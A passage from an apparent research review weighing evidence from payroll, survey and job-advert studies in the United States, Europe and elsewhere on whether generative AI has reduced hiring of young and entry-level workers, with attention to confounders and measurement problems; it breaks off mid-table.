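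A firm's circumstances can affect both whether it adopts AI and how many beginners it hires. A translation agency that loses its biggest client might stop taking on trainees and buy AI translation software to save money. A researcher would see an adopter hiring fewer beginners, although the lost client caused both changes. A fast-growing agency might buy the same software because it cannot recruit quickly enough, which would make AI appear to increase beginner hiring.

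In Danish records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable workers who did not use them. The monthly records show that the same people were already earning more before ChatGPT existed. Anyone with data for 2024 alone would have missed this and might have credited the chatbots with the difference.

The main weakness of the spending study is that firms that spent heavily on AI were already growing faster than firms that never adopted it. The heavy spenders typically grew by 8.9% in the year before they started buying AI, compared with 1.6% for firms that never did. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters with firms that would adopt later, which is a considerable improvement. Even so, entry-level employment in the two groups differed significantly in two of the 11 months tested before adoption, and total employment differed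 significantly in three.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. At $34 per employee a month, a 27-person firm would spend about $11,000 a year on AI. Ten per cent more staff is nearly three people, who would cost around $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. By the end of the second year, the estimated gain in total headcount reaches 57%, although few firms had been adopters for that long. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also questions whether such modest spending could have caused so much growth. Start-ups that buy software and hire staff just after raising money would produce the same pattern. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs.

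Selection could bias the résumé study in the other direction. About 24% of its adopters are in the information sector, which includes software, compared with 6% of non-adopters, and technology companies cut back sharply after the pandemic hiring boom. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for different trends among juniors and seniors in each broad industry. But the information sector also includes newspapers and film studios, so this adjustment may not remove the effect of a slump specific to software firms.

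They also found that adopters' employment had not been unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. That makes higher rates a less likely explanation, but rates were low for most of that period and never rose as steeply as in 2022 and 2023.

Adopters' hiring before ChatGPT gives more reason for doubt. From 2018 to 2022, junior employment at adopters grew about 14% faster in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, relative to the same comparison at non-adopters. By early 2025, about half of that gain had disappeared. A hiring boom followed by a correction would produce a similar pattern. But senior employment in the same occupations also boomed and then kept growing, so the correction would have to have affected only juniors.

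### What counts as adoption

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely depending on the question asked. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) listed better data on firms' AI adoption among researchers' greatest needs. The first, third and fourth measures in the table come from the studies above, and Kharazian and colleagues cite the other two for comparison.

| Sign of adoption | Firms covered | Share counted as adopters |
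|---|---|---|
| Advertised for a GenAI integrator | US firms in the résumé data, to March 2025 | 3.7% |
| Business says it uses AI in any function | US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Spent at least $100 on AI in three consecutive months | Ramp customers, to February 2026 | 26% |
| Employer encourages chatbot use | Danish workplaces in exposed occupations, late 2024 | 43% |
| Executive says the firm uses AI | US firms, November 2025 | 78% |

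If the true share of American firms using AI is close to the figure at the bottom of the table, most of the "non-adopters" in the résumé study were using it too. Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that they miss firms where staff use chatbots without an official project. They argue that this makes their estimate too small, because some affected firms are in the comparison group.

The Danish usage figures illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a chatbot reduces a workplace's junior hiring by 10% if all staff use it, and by proportionately less if fewer do. Hiring would then fall by about 9% in a workplace where 93% of staff use the chatbot and by 4% in one where 40% do. Comparing the two would show a fall of only about 5%, roughly half the true effect. This kind of misclassification can hide a small effect but is unlikely to hide a large one completely.

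The American measure may also pick up more than AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well adverts for specialists capture the use of ordinary chatbots, which need no specialist to install them. A company that advertises for an AI integrator may be reorganising in other ways too, such as moving routine work abroad, and the resulting loss of junior jobs would then look like an effect of AI. By contrast, Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, consisting mainly of subscriptions, so a "yes" in a survey may mean that a few people have ChatGPT accounts.

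### Firms that cut hiring before they adopt

In May 2023, IBM said it would pause or slow hiring for back-office jobs because it expected AI to replace about 7,800 of them within five years. That meant fewer openings for applicants before the software could do the work. If a study dates adoption from a firm's first use of AI, this kind of decline looks like a pre-trend, meaning a trend that began before adoption. If the study counts the firm as a non-adopter, the freeze lowers hiring in the comparison group, and the study understates AI's effect.

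Hosseini and Lichtinger think junior employment may have begun to fall so soon after ChatGPT's release because firms anticipated AI's effects. Only about one in 20 of the firms they class as adopters had advertised for an AI integrator by the end of 2022. But slowing recruitment early costs less than dismissing people later, and mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023.

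But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their event study. If most adopters had cut junior hiring before they advertised for an integrator, junior employment should already have been falling in the quarters before the advert, but the researchers found no significant decline then. A relatively small number of early adopters might account for most of the initial fall, or the adverts might be a poor guide to when firms started using AI.

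The Danish result also doesn't rule out that employers cut entry-level hiring in anticipation of AI. If employers of every kind became cautious about hiring beginners because of what they had read about AI, those who encouraged chatbots would look no different from those who did not. Humlum and Vestergaard list such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the overall decline in early-career jobs, along with the state of the economy.

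Surveys suggest that most firms expect only small effects. Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms increasingly expected AI to reduce their hiring slightly, particularly of workers without college degrees, a group that could include many support agents.

Managers' expectations also depend on how well their firm is doing. In Rost and Stephany's German survey, 41.9% of managers at firms with persistently falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% at other firms. Firm size and sector did not explain the difference. Managers under pressure may be quicker to look for savings from AI, or they may attribute to AI cuts they would have had to make anyway. Either way, a study that used managers' expectations to measure anticipation would also be measuring weak sales.

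### How adoption affects other firms

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't assumes that AI does not affect hiring at the non-adopters. Suppose two translation agencies each hire ten trainees a year, and one adopts AI. The table shows two ways this could affect the other agency.

| What happens | Trainees at the adopter | Trainees at the rival | Apparent effect of AI | Total trainees |
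|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 10 | 10 | | 20 |
| The adopter lowers its prices and takes the rival's clients | 10 | 6 | +4 | 16 |
| The adopter recruits less and the rival hires the people it turns away | 6 | 14 | −8 | 20 |

In the middle row, AI appears to help beginners even though there are fewer jobs for them overall. In the last row, it appears to do them great harm even though the same number find jobs. A study of adopters can therefore get the direction of the effect on the whole occupation wrong, even if it measures adoption perfectly and firms adopt at random.

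Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects of AI on workers and firms in Denmark that were not using it, and found little sign of them. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked before and after ChatGPT's release, and 99.5% of people who did not use chatbots said that AI had not affected their earnings. They also argue that adopters can affect their rivals only if something changes at the adopters, such as their prices or hiring, and they found no change in employment or earnings at those firms. The argument is reasonable for Denmark up to 2024, but it would not cover an agency that handles more orders with the same staff.

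Nobody has yet tracked what happens to the beginners whom American firms no longer hire after adopting AI. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. If this is common, part of the 9% gap in the résumé study comes from beginners moving to firms that haven't adopted AI, and the loss of entry-level jobs across the economy is smaller than the gap suggests.

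## What has happened to pay, and where do the young people who are not hired go?

Changes in pay can help show why fewer young people work in jobs exposed to AI. Starting pay should fall if employers want fewer beginners, because more applicants compete for each post, and rise if fewer young people want the jobs. So far, pay has not moved much in either direction.

### Base salaries and total earnings

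Using annual base salaries from ADP's records and adjusting for inflation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary growth between more and less exposed occupations at any age. A change in the mix of workers can distort an average, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure among young new hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones. All these differences are small compared with the gap of roughly 20 percentage points in young workers' employment.

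Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime, commission, shares and tips, which tend to be largest in well-paid exposed jobs. If a bank pays a junior analyst a salary of $110,000 and a bonus of $50,000, then halves the bonus, the analyst's pay falls by 16% but the ADP figures do not change.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* found that earnings of workers aged 22 to 24 grew slightly more slowly in exposed industries than in others. The study uses government records of everything an employer pays, including bonuses and overtime, which may be why it shows a slowdown that base salaries do not. But total earnings also fall when people work fewer hours, so the slowdown may not mean lower rates of pay.

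*AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, a 2025 paper by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, bases the claim in its title on a comparison of occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. The timing complicates any such comparison. In the tight job market after the pandemic, wages rose fastest in low-paid work such as restaurant and warehouse jobs, which are also the jobs least exposed to AI. So pay in exposed occupations would have fallen behind even without ChatGPT.

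### Why pay might stay flat while hiring falls

Employers rarely cut salaries and are reluctant to offer new recruits less than the last group received. A firm that needs fewer trainees may therefore keep its advertised salary and hire six people instead of ten. This explanation becomes less convincing with time, because prices have risen every year since 2022 and an employer could have reduced the real cost of beginners by leaving starting salaries unchanged.

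Average pay can also change because different people hold the jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used the monthly Current Population Survey to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. Real hourly earnings rose by about 2% more in occupations where AI's abilities had grown more, but the difference disappeared among workers of the same age and education. Average pay had risen more in those occupations because their workforce had become older and better educated. For workers under 30, the estimate was a gain of 0.6%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the survey can't rule out a modest fall in their pay.

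In their paper *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson offer a third explanation, which is that the effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks software takes over. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and those who can may earn more even as employment falls. If it takes over the difficult tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment may rise. Their examples are accounting clerks, whose pay rose as their numbers fell, and inventory clerks, whose pay fell as their numbers grew.

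AI could both raise and lower pay in customer support. A chatbot that resets passwords could raise it by leaving human agents with the complaints, while an assistant that suggests an expert's reply could lower it by making expertise less valuable. If employers use both, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Flat pay is therefore consistent with AI having either a large effect on beginners or little effect on them.

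### Recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026

Young people who miss out on a job exposed to AI might keep looking, take a different kind of job, or stop looking, perhaps to return to education. Only those who keep looking count as unemployed, because the official US definition requires a person without work to have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks.

Fairlie and Wu studied unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. According to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), the rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. It had not risen significantly from earlier summers, or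 relative to the rates for graduates aged 30 to 49 or young people without degrees.

Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", their term for graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking. Including them added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026. If AI had discouraged large numbers of graduates from looking for work, this measure should have included at least some of them.

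The choice of starting date affects how bad the figures look. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Employers were still short of staff in early 2023, so a comparison that starts then makes the increase look large. Fairlie and Wu's comparison could understate AI's effect, because three of their four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release, when AI may already have been reducing hiring.

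### What the survey is too small to detect

"No significant increase" may also mean that the survey included too few people to detect one. The Current Population Survey reaches only 30 to 63 support agents aged 22 to 25 in any month. A count of n people typically has a random error of about 1/√n, which is about 15% for 45 agents. The error in a comparison of two months is about 21% (15% × √2). A change has to be about twice that size, or roughly 42%, before researchers can be reasonably sure that it is not due to chance.

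Combining a year of interviews helps less than one might expect, because many of them are with the same people. Each household is in the survey for four months, out for eight and then in for another four, so a year's 540 interviews with young agents cover only about 150 different people.

| Interviews combined | Different young support agents | Typical error in the count | Smallest change that would stand out |
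|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 45 | 15% | 41% |
| One year | about 150 | 8% | 23% |

These figures are rough, and the survey's weighting adds further error. Even so, they imply that if the number of young support agents fell by 19%, matching the overall shortfall in the ADP data, comparing two full years of survey data would fail to detect the drop more than half the time. Translators are a far smaller occupation, so the survey provides almost no information about young ones.

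Estimates for all recent graduates are more precise, but still not precise enough to detect small changes. If the survey reaches 1,500 different graduates each summer who are working or looking for work, and their unemployment rate is around 7%, the margin of error on the change between two summers is about 1.9 points. An increase from 6.3% to 7.3% would be well within that margin.

AI could eliminate many entry-level jobs without raising unemployment much. Suppose 50 of every 100 graduates normally start in occupations exposed to AI, and employers cut those openings by 10%. If three of the five graduates affected take less exposed jobs, one returns to study and one keeps looking, the unemployment rate rises by only about one percentage point. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but weak evidence against a 10% cut in exposed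 hiring.

### Fewer young people entering exposed jobs

Dominski and colleagues used the same survey to compare hundreds of occupations at once. They had language models from three companies rate how much of each of about 99,000 small tasks AI could do at four stages, from the software available before ChatGPT to today's agents. They then tested whether employment changed more in occupations where these scores had risen most. They report results per standard deviation of that rise, which is roughly the gap between a typical office-support job and a typical computing job.

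From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation, while the number of older workers did not change significantly. The same test on periods ending before ChatGPT's release showed no decline among young workers. In the quarter of occupations where AI's abilities grew most, the number of young workers fell by about 9%. It rose by about 3% in the quarter where they grew least.

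This survey result is important support for the ADP finding because the survey represents the whole country and includes small firms and the self-employed. Customer service representatives accounted for 35% of the decline in young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Management analysts, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks were among the next four occupations, which each accounted for 5% to 8%. The total number of management analysts has been rising, so the decline among young ones is one of the few signs that junior analysts have fared worse than senior ones.

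The size of the decline is uncertain. The estimated fall was about 3% per standard deviation for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, but about 8% for the three years ending one quarter later. The number of young workers is unlikely to have dropped that quickly, so some of the jump is probably survey noise. A government shutdown also prevented any interviews in October 2025. Averaging over every quarter since early 2023 gives a decline of about 5%, which may be a safer figure.

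Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise: the estimate is −0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a support agent cannot add to the unemployment rate for support agents. The result is evidence against widespread layoffs of young workers, but it doesn't show that the people who were never hired found work elsewhere.

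Dominski and colleagues matched respondents' answers from month to month and found that fewer young people were entering exposed occupations from unemployment or from outside the workforce. The fall was about 0.5 people a month for every 100 young workers in the occupation, and was only weakly significant. The number arriving from other occupations did not change.

*Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, by the Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco (2026), also traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into these jobs. Layoffs and difficulty finding work among the unemployed played a smaller part. A student who accepts an offer before graduating makes this kind of move and never counts as unemployed, so the finding could mean that fewer students have a job waiting when they finish.

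In early 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

None of these studies follows the people who were not hired, so where they went is largely a matter of inference. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of the jobs that young workers lost in exposed ones, which suggests that many found less exposed work. They do not all seem to have taken jobs that don't require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute reports, from New York Fed figures, that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years. That share is still lower than it was for people who graduated after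 the Great Recession. Some may have gone into less exposed jobs that do require a degree, such as nursing and teaching.

### Young people without degrees

Dominski and colleagues found the clearest job losses among young people without a degree, although most public discussion of AI and entry-level jobs is about graduates. The number of young non-graduates employed fell by about 9% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure to AI. For young graduates the estimated fall was about 3%, but the margin of error is too wide to tell whether they lost jobs.

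The Economic Policy Institute argues that if AI were driving the weak job market, young graduates should be doing worse than young people without degrees, because they are more exposed to AI. On the institute's measure of exposure, where the average occupation scores zero, young graduates score 1.00 and young people without degrees score −0.61. Yet unemployment has risen by similar amounts in both groups. In *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, Ozimek and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, also point to a weak job market for young adults both with and without degrees. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) found a marked slowdown even in summer hiring of teenagers, in work that AI barely touches.

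These findings make it hard to blame AI for most of the rise in youth unemployment, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in particular occupations. An average score for everyone without a degree combines builders and cooks with support agents, and office support employs a larger share of young people without degrees (11.8%) than of young graduates (9.9%). Graduates who can't find office work may also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, which would spread the unemployment across both groups.

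### Signs of layoffs among exposed graduates

The household survey gives one reason to doubt that reduced hiring is the only change. Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates who had last worked in more exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure, and by similar amounts in each age group. These people had already held jobs, so some had probably been laid off, although others may have quit. Over the same period, the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in exposed occupations grew. Employers may therefore be replacing some graduates with others, or more graduates may be competing for the same jobs.

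California's unemployment insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on a small sample. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) grouped claims by how exposed the claimant's last job was to AI. By May 2026, they had found early signs of disruption but no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed jobs, according to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026). In a statement quoted by TechInformed, Hyman said the signs appeared in certain regions such as the San Francisco Bay Area, in some technology-heavy sectors and among highly exposed workers with degrees.

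This agrees with the household survey on exposed graduates, but it is weak evidence. The Bay Area's technology companies have been cutting staff since late 2022 for several reasons, and a claim does not record whether AI contributed to the job loss. Claims also leave out people who quickly find new work. The main limitation is that they leave out most beginners who were never hired, because people generally need recent earnings to qualify for benefits.

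## Do other countries show the same pattern?

ChatGPT became available in most rich countries at the same time as in the United States, but employers there recruit under different conditions. Swedish law protects longer-serving staff, French permanent contracts are costly to end, and Finns tend to start their careers later than Americans. If AI reduces entry-level hiring whatever the local conditions, young workers in exposed occupations should have fallen behind in all these countries, whereas a decline with specifically American causes should appear only in the United States.

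Comparing countries is an imperfect test of AI's effect because a similar decline in entry-level hiring in several of them could have another shared cause. The central banks of Britain, Sweden and the euro area all began raising interest rates between December 2021 and July 2022, and office staff in all these places started working from home in 2020.

### Britain

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, analysed millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Each firm's exposure to AI was the average score of its employees' occupations, so a firm with mostly accountants would score higher than one with mostly cleaners, whether or not either had bought any AI. Klein Teeselink then compared more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT's release.

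Employment fell by 4.5% at UK firms highly exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). Junior posts fell by 5.8% and accounted for almost all of the decline. These firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise a new vacancy. More and less exposed firms had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release and gradually diverged afterwards.

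The percentages probably describe firms at the extreme of the exposure scale. Serôdio, in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, attributes the 4.5% to "maximally exposed firms". Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, cite a much smaller figure from the same study, 0.4% fewer junior positions for each standard deviation increase in exposure. At that rate, a firm with 250 junior staff would have one fewer than a similar firm whose exposure was one standard deviation lower.

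In a review for the International Labour Organization, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) call the British study potentially the strongest evidence of effects beyond freelance platforms. They caution that LinkedIn probably over-represents professionals and that other shocks are hard to rule out with 30 months of data.

Adverts fell most for technical jobs, including data analysts, and rose slightly for customer-facing jobs such as sales representatives. The fall is a sign of weaker demand for data analysts, but the figures don't separate beginners from experienced analysts. The rise in sales adverts is weak evidence about demand for support agents, who answer routine questions more often than they sell.

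In an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink suggests that firms may be hiring less because they are unsure whether they will still need new hires in a few years, rather than because AI already does the work. That would be another case of employers anticipating AI, like IBM's 2023 hiring pause.

Serôdio points out that British employment has grown faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others. The steepest job losses among 16-to-24-year-olds were in sectors with low exposure, such as retail and hospitality. AI therefore can't explain most of Britain's youth jobs slump. But shops and restaurants employ so many young people that job losses there could easily hide a smaller cut in jobs for trainee accountants or analysts.

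### Sweden

Swedish employers report every wage payment to the tax authority each month, so researchers have records of all employees instead of a sample. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses these records from 2019 to mid-2025. Within each employer, it compares employment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with employment in the rest, much as the within-firm estimates from American payrolls do.

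By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to the others, with an uncertainty range of 4.9% to 5.8%. The fall was 4.9% for ages 26 to 30 and 1.3% for ages 31 to 34. It was smaller still for people in their late thirties and forties, and employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3%. The gap for the youngest group was close to zero until the end of 2023, then reached 2.9% in the first half of 2024.

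The two groups of occupations had not moved exactly in parallel before ChatGPT. For young workers, the earlier differences were much smaller than 5.5% and showed no clear trend, so they are not a serious problem. For the over-50s, extending the earlier trend would predict a larger gain than the one observed, so their gain is not evidence of an AI effect.

The occupation codes are a bigger worry. They come from a separate annual register, and the latest edition available was for 2023. From 2024 onwards, the researchers recorded people under the job they had held in 2023 or earlier, so a student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a support agent in 2024 still counted as a shop worker. Someone whose first job began in 2024 often had no code and dropped out of the analysis. The share of workers without a code rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

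Suppose an employer has 100 support agents aged 22 to 25. During 2024, 30 of them leave or turn 26, and the employer replaces them with 30 young people who have never done support work. The employer still has 100 young agents, but the data show 70. This kind of error would appear in 2024, look like a fall in hiring, and affect the youngest group most, followed by people in their late twenties. These are the main features of the Swedish result, although a real decline would have them too.

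Lodefalk and colleagues argue that outdated codes would make the measured decline too small. For graduates moving out of student jobs, outdated codes seem to make it too large. Lodefalk and colleagues also note that only 13% of young people who first appeared in the records in 2023 worked in the most exposed occupations, compared with 28% of all workers, so missing newcomers should matter less in those occupations. That is a fair point about newcomers, but it doesn't cover graduates who already had a code from a student job.

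The raw totals add to the doubt, because they show employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falling by 44% in the most exposed occupations between October 2022 and early 2025, and by 11% in the others. In the American payroll data, employment of the same age group in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 12% between November 2022 and June 2026. The 5.5% estimate is much lower than the 44% fall partly because it gives equal weight to every employer, including many that had few or no young staff in exposed jobs.

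Sweden's seniority rules could also explain the age pattern. Employers generally have to lay off their most recent recruits first, so young workers would lose more jobs than older workers in a downturn even without AI. This effect should show up as dismissals, but Lodefalk and colleagues report in a later ProMarket article that the change in separations was only about a quarter as large as the change in hires. If the hiring figures are sound, seniority rules could therefore explain only a small part of the decline.

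Örebro University, where most of the team works, says the clearest declines are in software development and customer service, but the paper's figures for young support agents are noisier than those for developers. Employment fell more sharply among payroll administrators aged 22 to 25, to about 60% of its October 2022 level by early 2025. Women hold 82% of payroll jobs and 66% of customer-service and reception jobs, which helps to explain why the average decline since ChatGPT's release was 1.6% for young women and 0.7% for young men.

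Swedish job adverts are weaker evidence of an AI effect. Lodefalk and colleagues analysed 4.6 million adverts posted on the public employment service's website between January 2020 and February 2026. Adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022. They fell by a further 6% or so after ChatGPT's release, but this fall was not statistically significant. When the researchers used the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* instead of their own index, more of the decline came after the release.

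### Finland

Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the main analyses of the American payroll study using Finland's national income register, which covers essentially all wages. They followed an average of 1.29 million private-sector employees a month up to September 2025. Because Finns finish their studies later than Americans, they looked at workers aged 26 to 30 as well as 22 to 25.

Employment of young people declined slightly after 2022, but by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations. There was no lasting gap when occupations were ranked by the *GPTs are GPTs* scores or by Claude usage, or when automation was separated from complementary use. Within the same firm, employment of young workers had, if anything, grown more in the exposed jobs. Total earnings, which would reflect a cut in bonuses, also moved together in more and less exposed occupations.

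The within-firm comparison covers only firms with at least ten employees in the relevant age group every month, so it could miss a decline at small employers. The simple headcounts have no such minimum, and they show the same result.

Low adoption is an unlikely explanation. The share of employed Finns who had used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite an American survey that measured workplace use at 46% in mid-2025 and 36% that December, although the two surveys' questions may differ.

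Sweden and Finland show opposite results even though their economies are similar. Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the exposure measure the Finnish team preferred, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that vocational training may lead young Finns into less exposed jobs, or that Finnish employers recruit differently. The difference could also come from the occupation codes, because the Finnish income data include their own, which should be more up to date than a 2023 register.

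### France, Germany and Switzerland

The French study by Palladino and colleagues (2026) looks at permanent contracts. Meng and Chen report that it found both less hiring and fewer contract endings among young workers in highly exposed jobs, but they don't give the size of either fall. Less hiring lowers employment, while fewer contract endings raise it. If a bank that normally hires 100 young analysts a year and loses 100 instead hires 80 and loses 80, it employs as many as before, but 20 fewer young people get jobs there.

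The French result is evidence that entry has become harder, not that fewer young people work in exposed jobs. It also resembles an ordinary cautious labour market, in which fewer people change jobs. Data on permanent contracts also leave out the many young people in France who start on temporary ones.

In France, PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found no clear relationship between exposure to AI and growth in job adverts from 2018 to 2025. PwC sells advice on AI, and its totals do not separate junior adverts from the rest. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the overall effect on jobs as still uncertain.

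German studies are no more conclusive. Arntz and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Rost and Stephany, found lower employment among people aged 20 to 29 where AI exposure was higher. The difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for remote work and Germany's recession, and they consider the recession the main cause. Storm and colleagues (2025) found no meaningful job losses on average, but gains for workers with deep expertise and a higher risk of displacement for those without it. Workers without deep expertise aren't always young, so this is only indirect evidence about beginners.

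Swiss evidence suggests that some of the change may come from young people. Goller and colleagues (2025) studied the apprenticeship market, through which many Swiss teenagers enter office work. After ChatGPT's release, young people searched much less for apprenticeships that demand strong cognitive and language skills. The number of contracts signed did not fall immediately, but according to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's summary, the quality of applicants for commercial office jobs declined. If capable applicants avoid these careers, youth employment in them could eventually fall even if employers want as many beginners as before.

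### What the comparison can establish

The table lists the national results alongside those of the American payroll study and the Danish study of workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Neither Meng and Chen nor Rost and Stephany give dates for the French and German findings.

| Country | Data | Group | Period | Effect of exposure or adoption | Direct measure of AI adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
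| United States | Payrolls of ADP clients | Aged 22–25 | 2021 to June 2026 | −19% across firms; about −5% within firms (not significant) | No |
| Britain | LinkedIn profiles | Junior posts | 2021 to 2025 | −5.8% at highly exposed firms | No |
| Sweden | All employees | Aged 22–25 | 2019 to mid-2025 | −5.5% within employers | No |
| Finland | All private-sector employees | Aged 22–30 | 2021 to September 2025 | None found | No |
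| France | Permanent contracts | Young workers | – | Fewer hires and fewer contract endings | No |
| Germany | Employment of young workers | Aged 20–29 | – | Negative, not significant | No |
| Denmark | All employees, linked to a survey | Early-career workers | To December 2024 | None found | Yes |

The effects are not directly comparable. The British figure probably comes from comparing firms at opposite ends of the exposure scale, while the Swedish one comes from comparing groups of occupations within the same employer. The closest American equivalent to the Swedish figure is the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is about the same size but much less precise.

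The British and Swedish results make it less likely that the American decline comes only from ADP's client base or something specific to the US economy. They are weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because most of these studies rank occupations with American exposure scores or a similar index, and all such rankings put office jobs near the top. Anything else that hurt graduate office work in several countries would look like an AI effect in each of them.

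*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by around 5 percentage points more in occupations whose AI exposure was two standard deviations higher. When the researchers also accounted for how easily people can do each job from home, the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

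Job adverts worldwide suggest that demand for work exposed to AI has weakened in many places, but not especially for beginners. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts for occupations with many exposed tasks fell by an average of 6.1% across 39 countries. Ando and colleagues (2026) also found a relative decline in adverts for exposed occupations across 110 economies. According to Rost and Stephany, the decline was not significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones.

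Finland's result is evidence that widespread AI use need not quickly reduce entry-level employment, but it does not show that AI has had no effect in America, where employers may use the same tools differently. Merola and colleagues describe a Korean survey of 5,512 workers in which about 52% used generative AI in their jobs. These workers saved an average of 3.8% of their working time but on average did not produce more, and they took part of the saving as extra leisure at work. An employer in that position would have little reason to cut recruitment, even though a survey would count it as having adopted AI.

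## Could something other than AI explain the decline?

The pandemic sent office staff home in 2020, employers recruited heavily in 2021, and interest rates began rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. All three changes affected the kinds of job that rank high in AI exposure, so a study that compares exposed occupations with others before and after November 2022 could attribute their effects to AI.

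Researchers can test a rival explanation by checking whether the decline began at the right time for it to be the cause. They can also control for the rival cause and see whether the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI remains. Controlling for remote work, for example, means comparing occupations that offer similar amounts of it but differ in AI exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with the ADP payroll data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The first column uses firms that appear in the records in every month since 2018, and the second uses firms that appear in every month since 2021.

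| What the estimate controls for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (weakly significant) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Among the controls, only education makes a large difference. But a control can remove the effect of a rival cause only if it measures that cause well, and it can also remove part of AI's own effect.

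### The end of the pandemic boom

Unemployment claims are some of the clearest evidence that AI-exposed jobs were weakening before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly counts of people claiming unemployment insurance in each US state from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate unemployment risk for 22 broad occupational groups. This risk is roughly the chance that a worker in the group is claiming benefits in a given month. In the most exposed groups, it reached a low in early 2022 and then rose. It levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when an effect of AI should have been growing.

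The table shows the average risk in five of these groups.

| Occupational group | 2015–2019 | 2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
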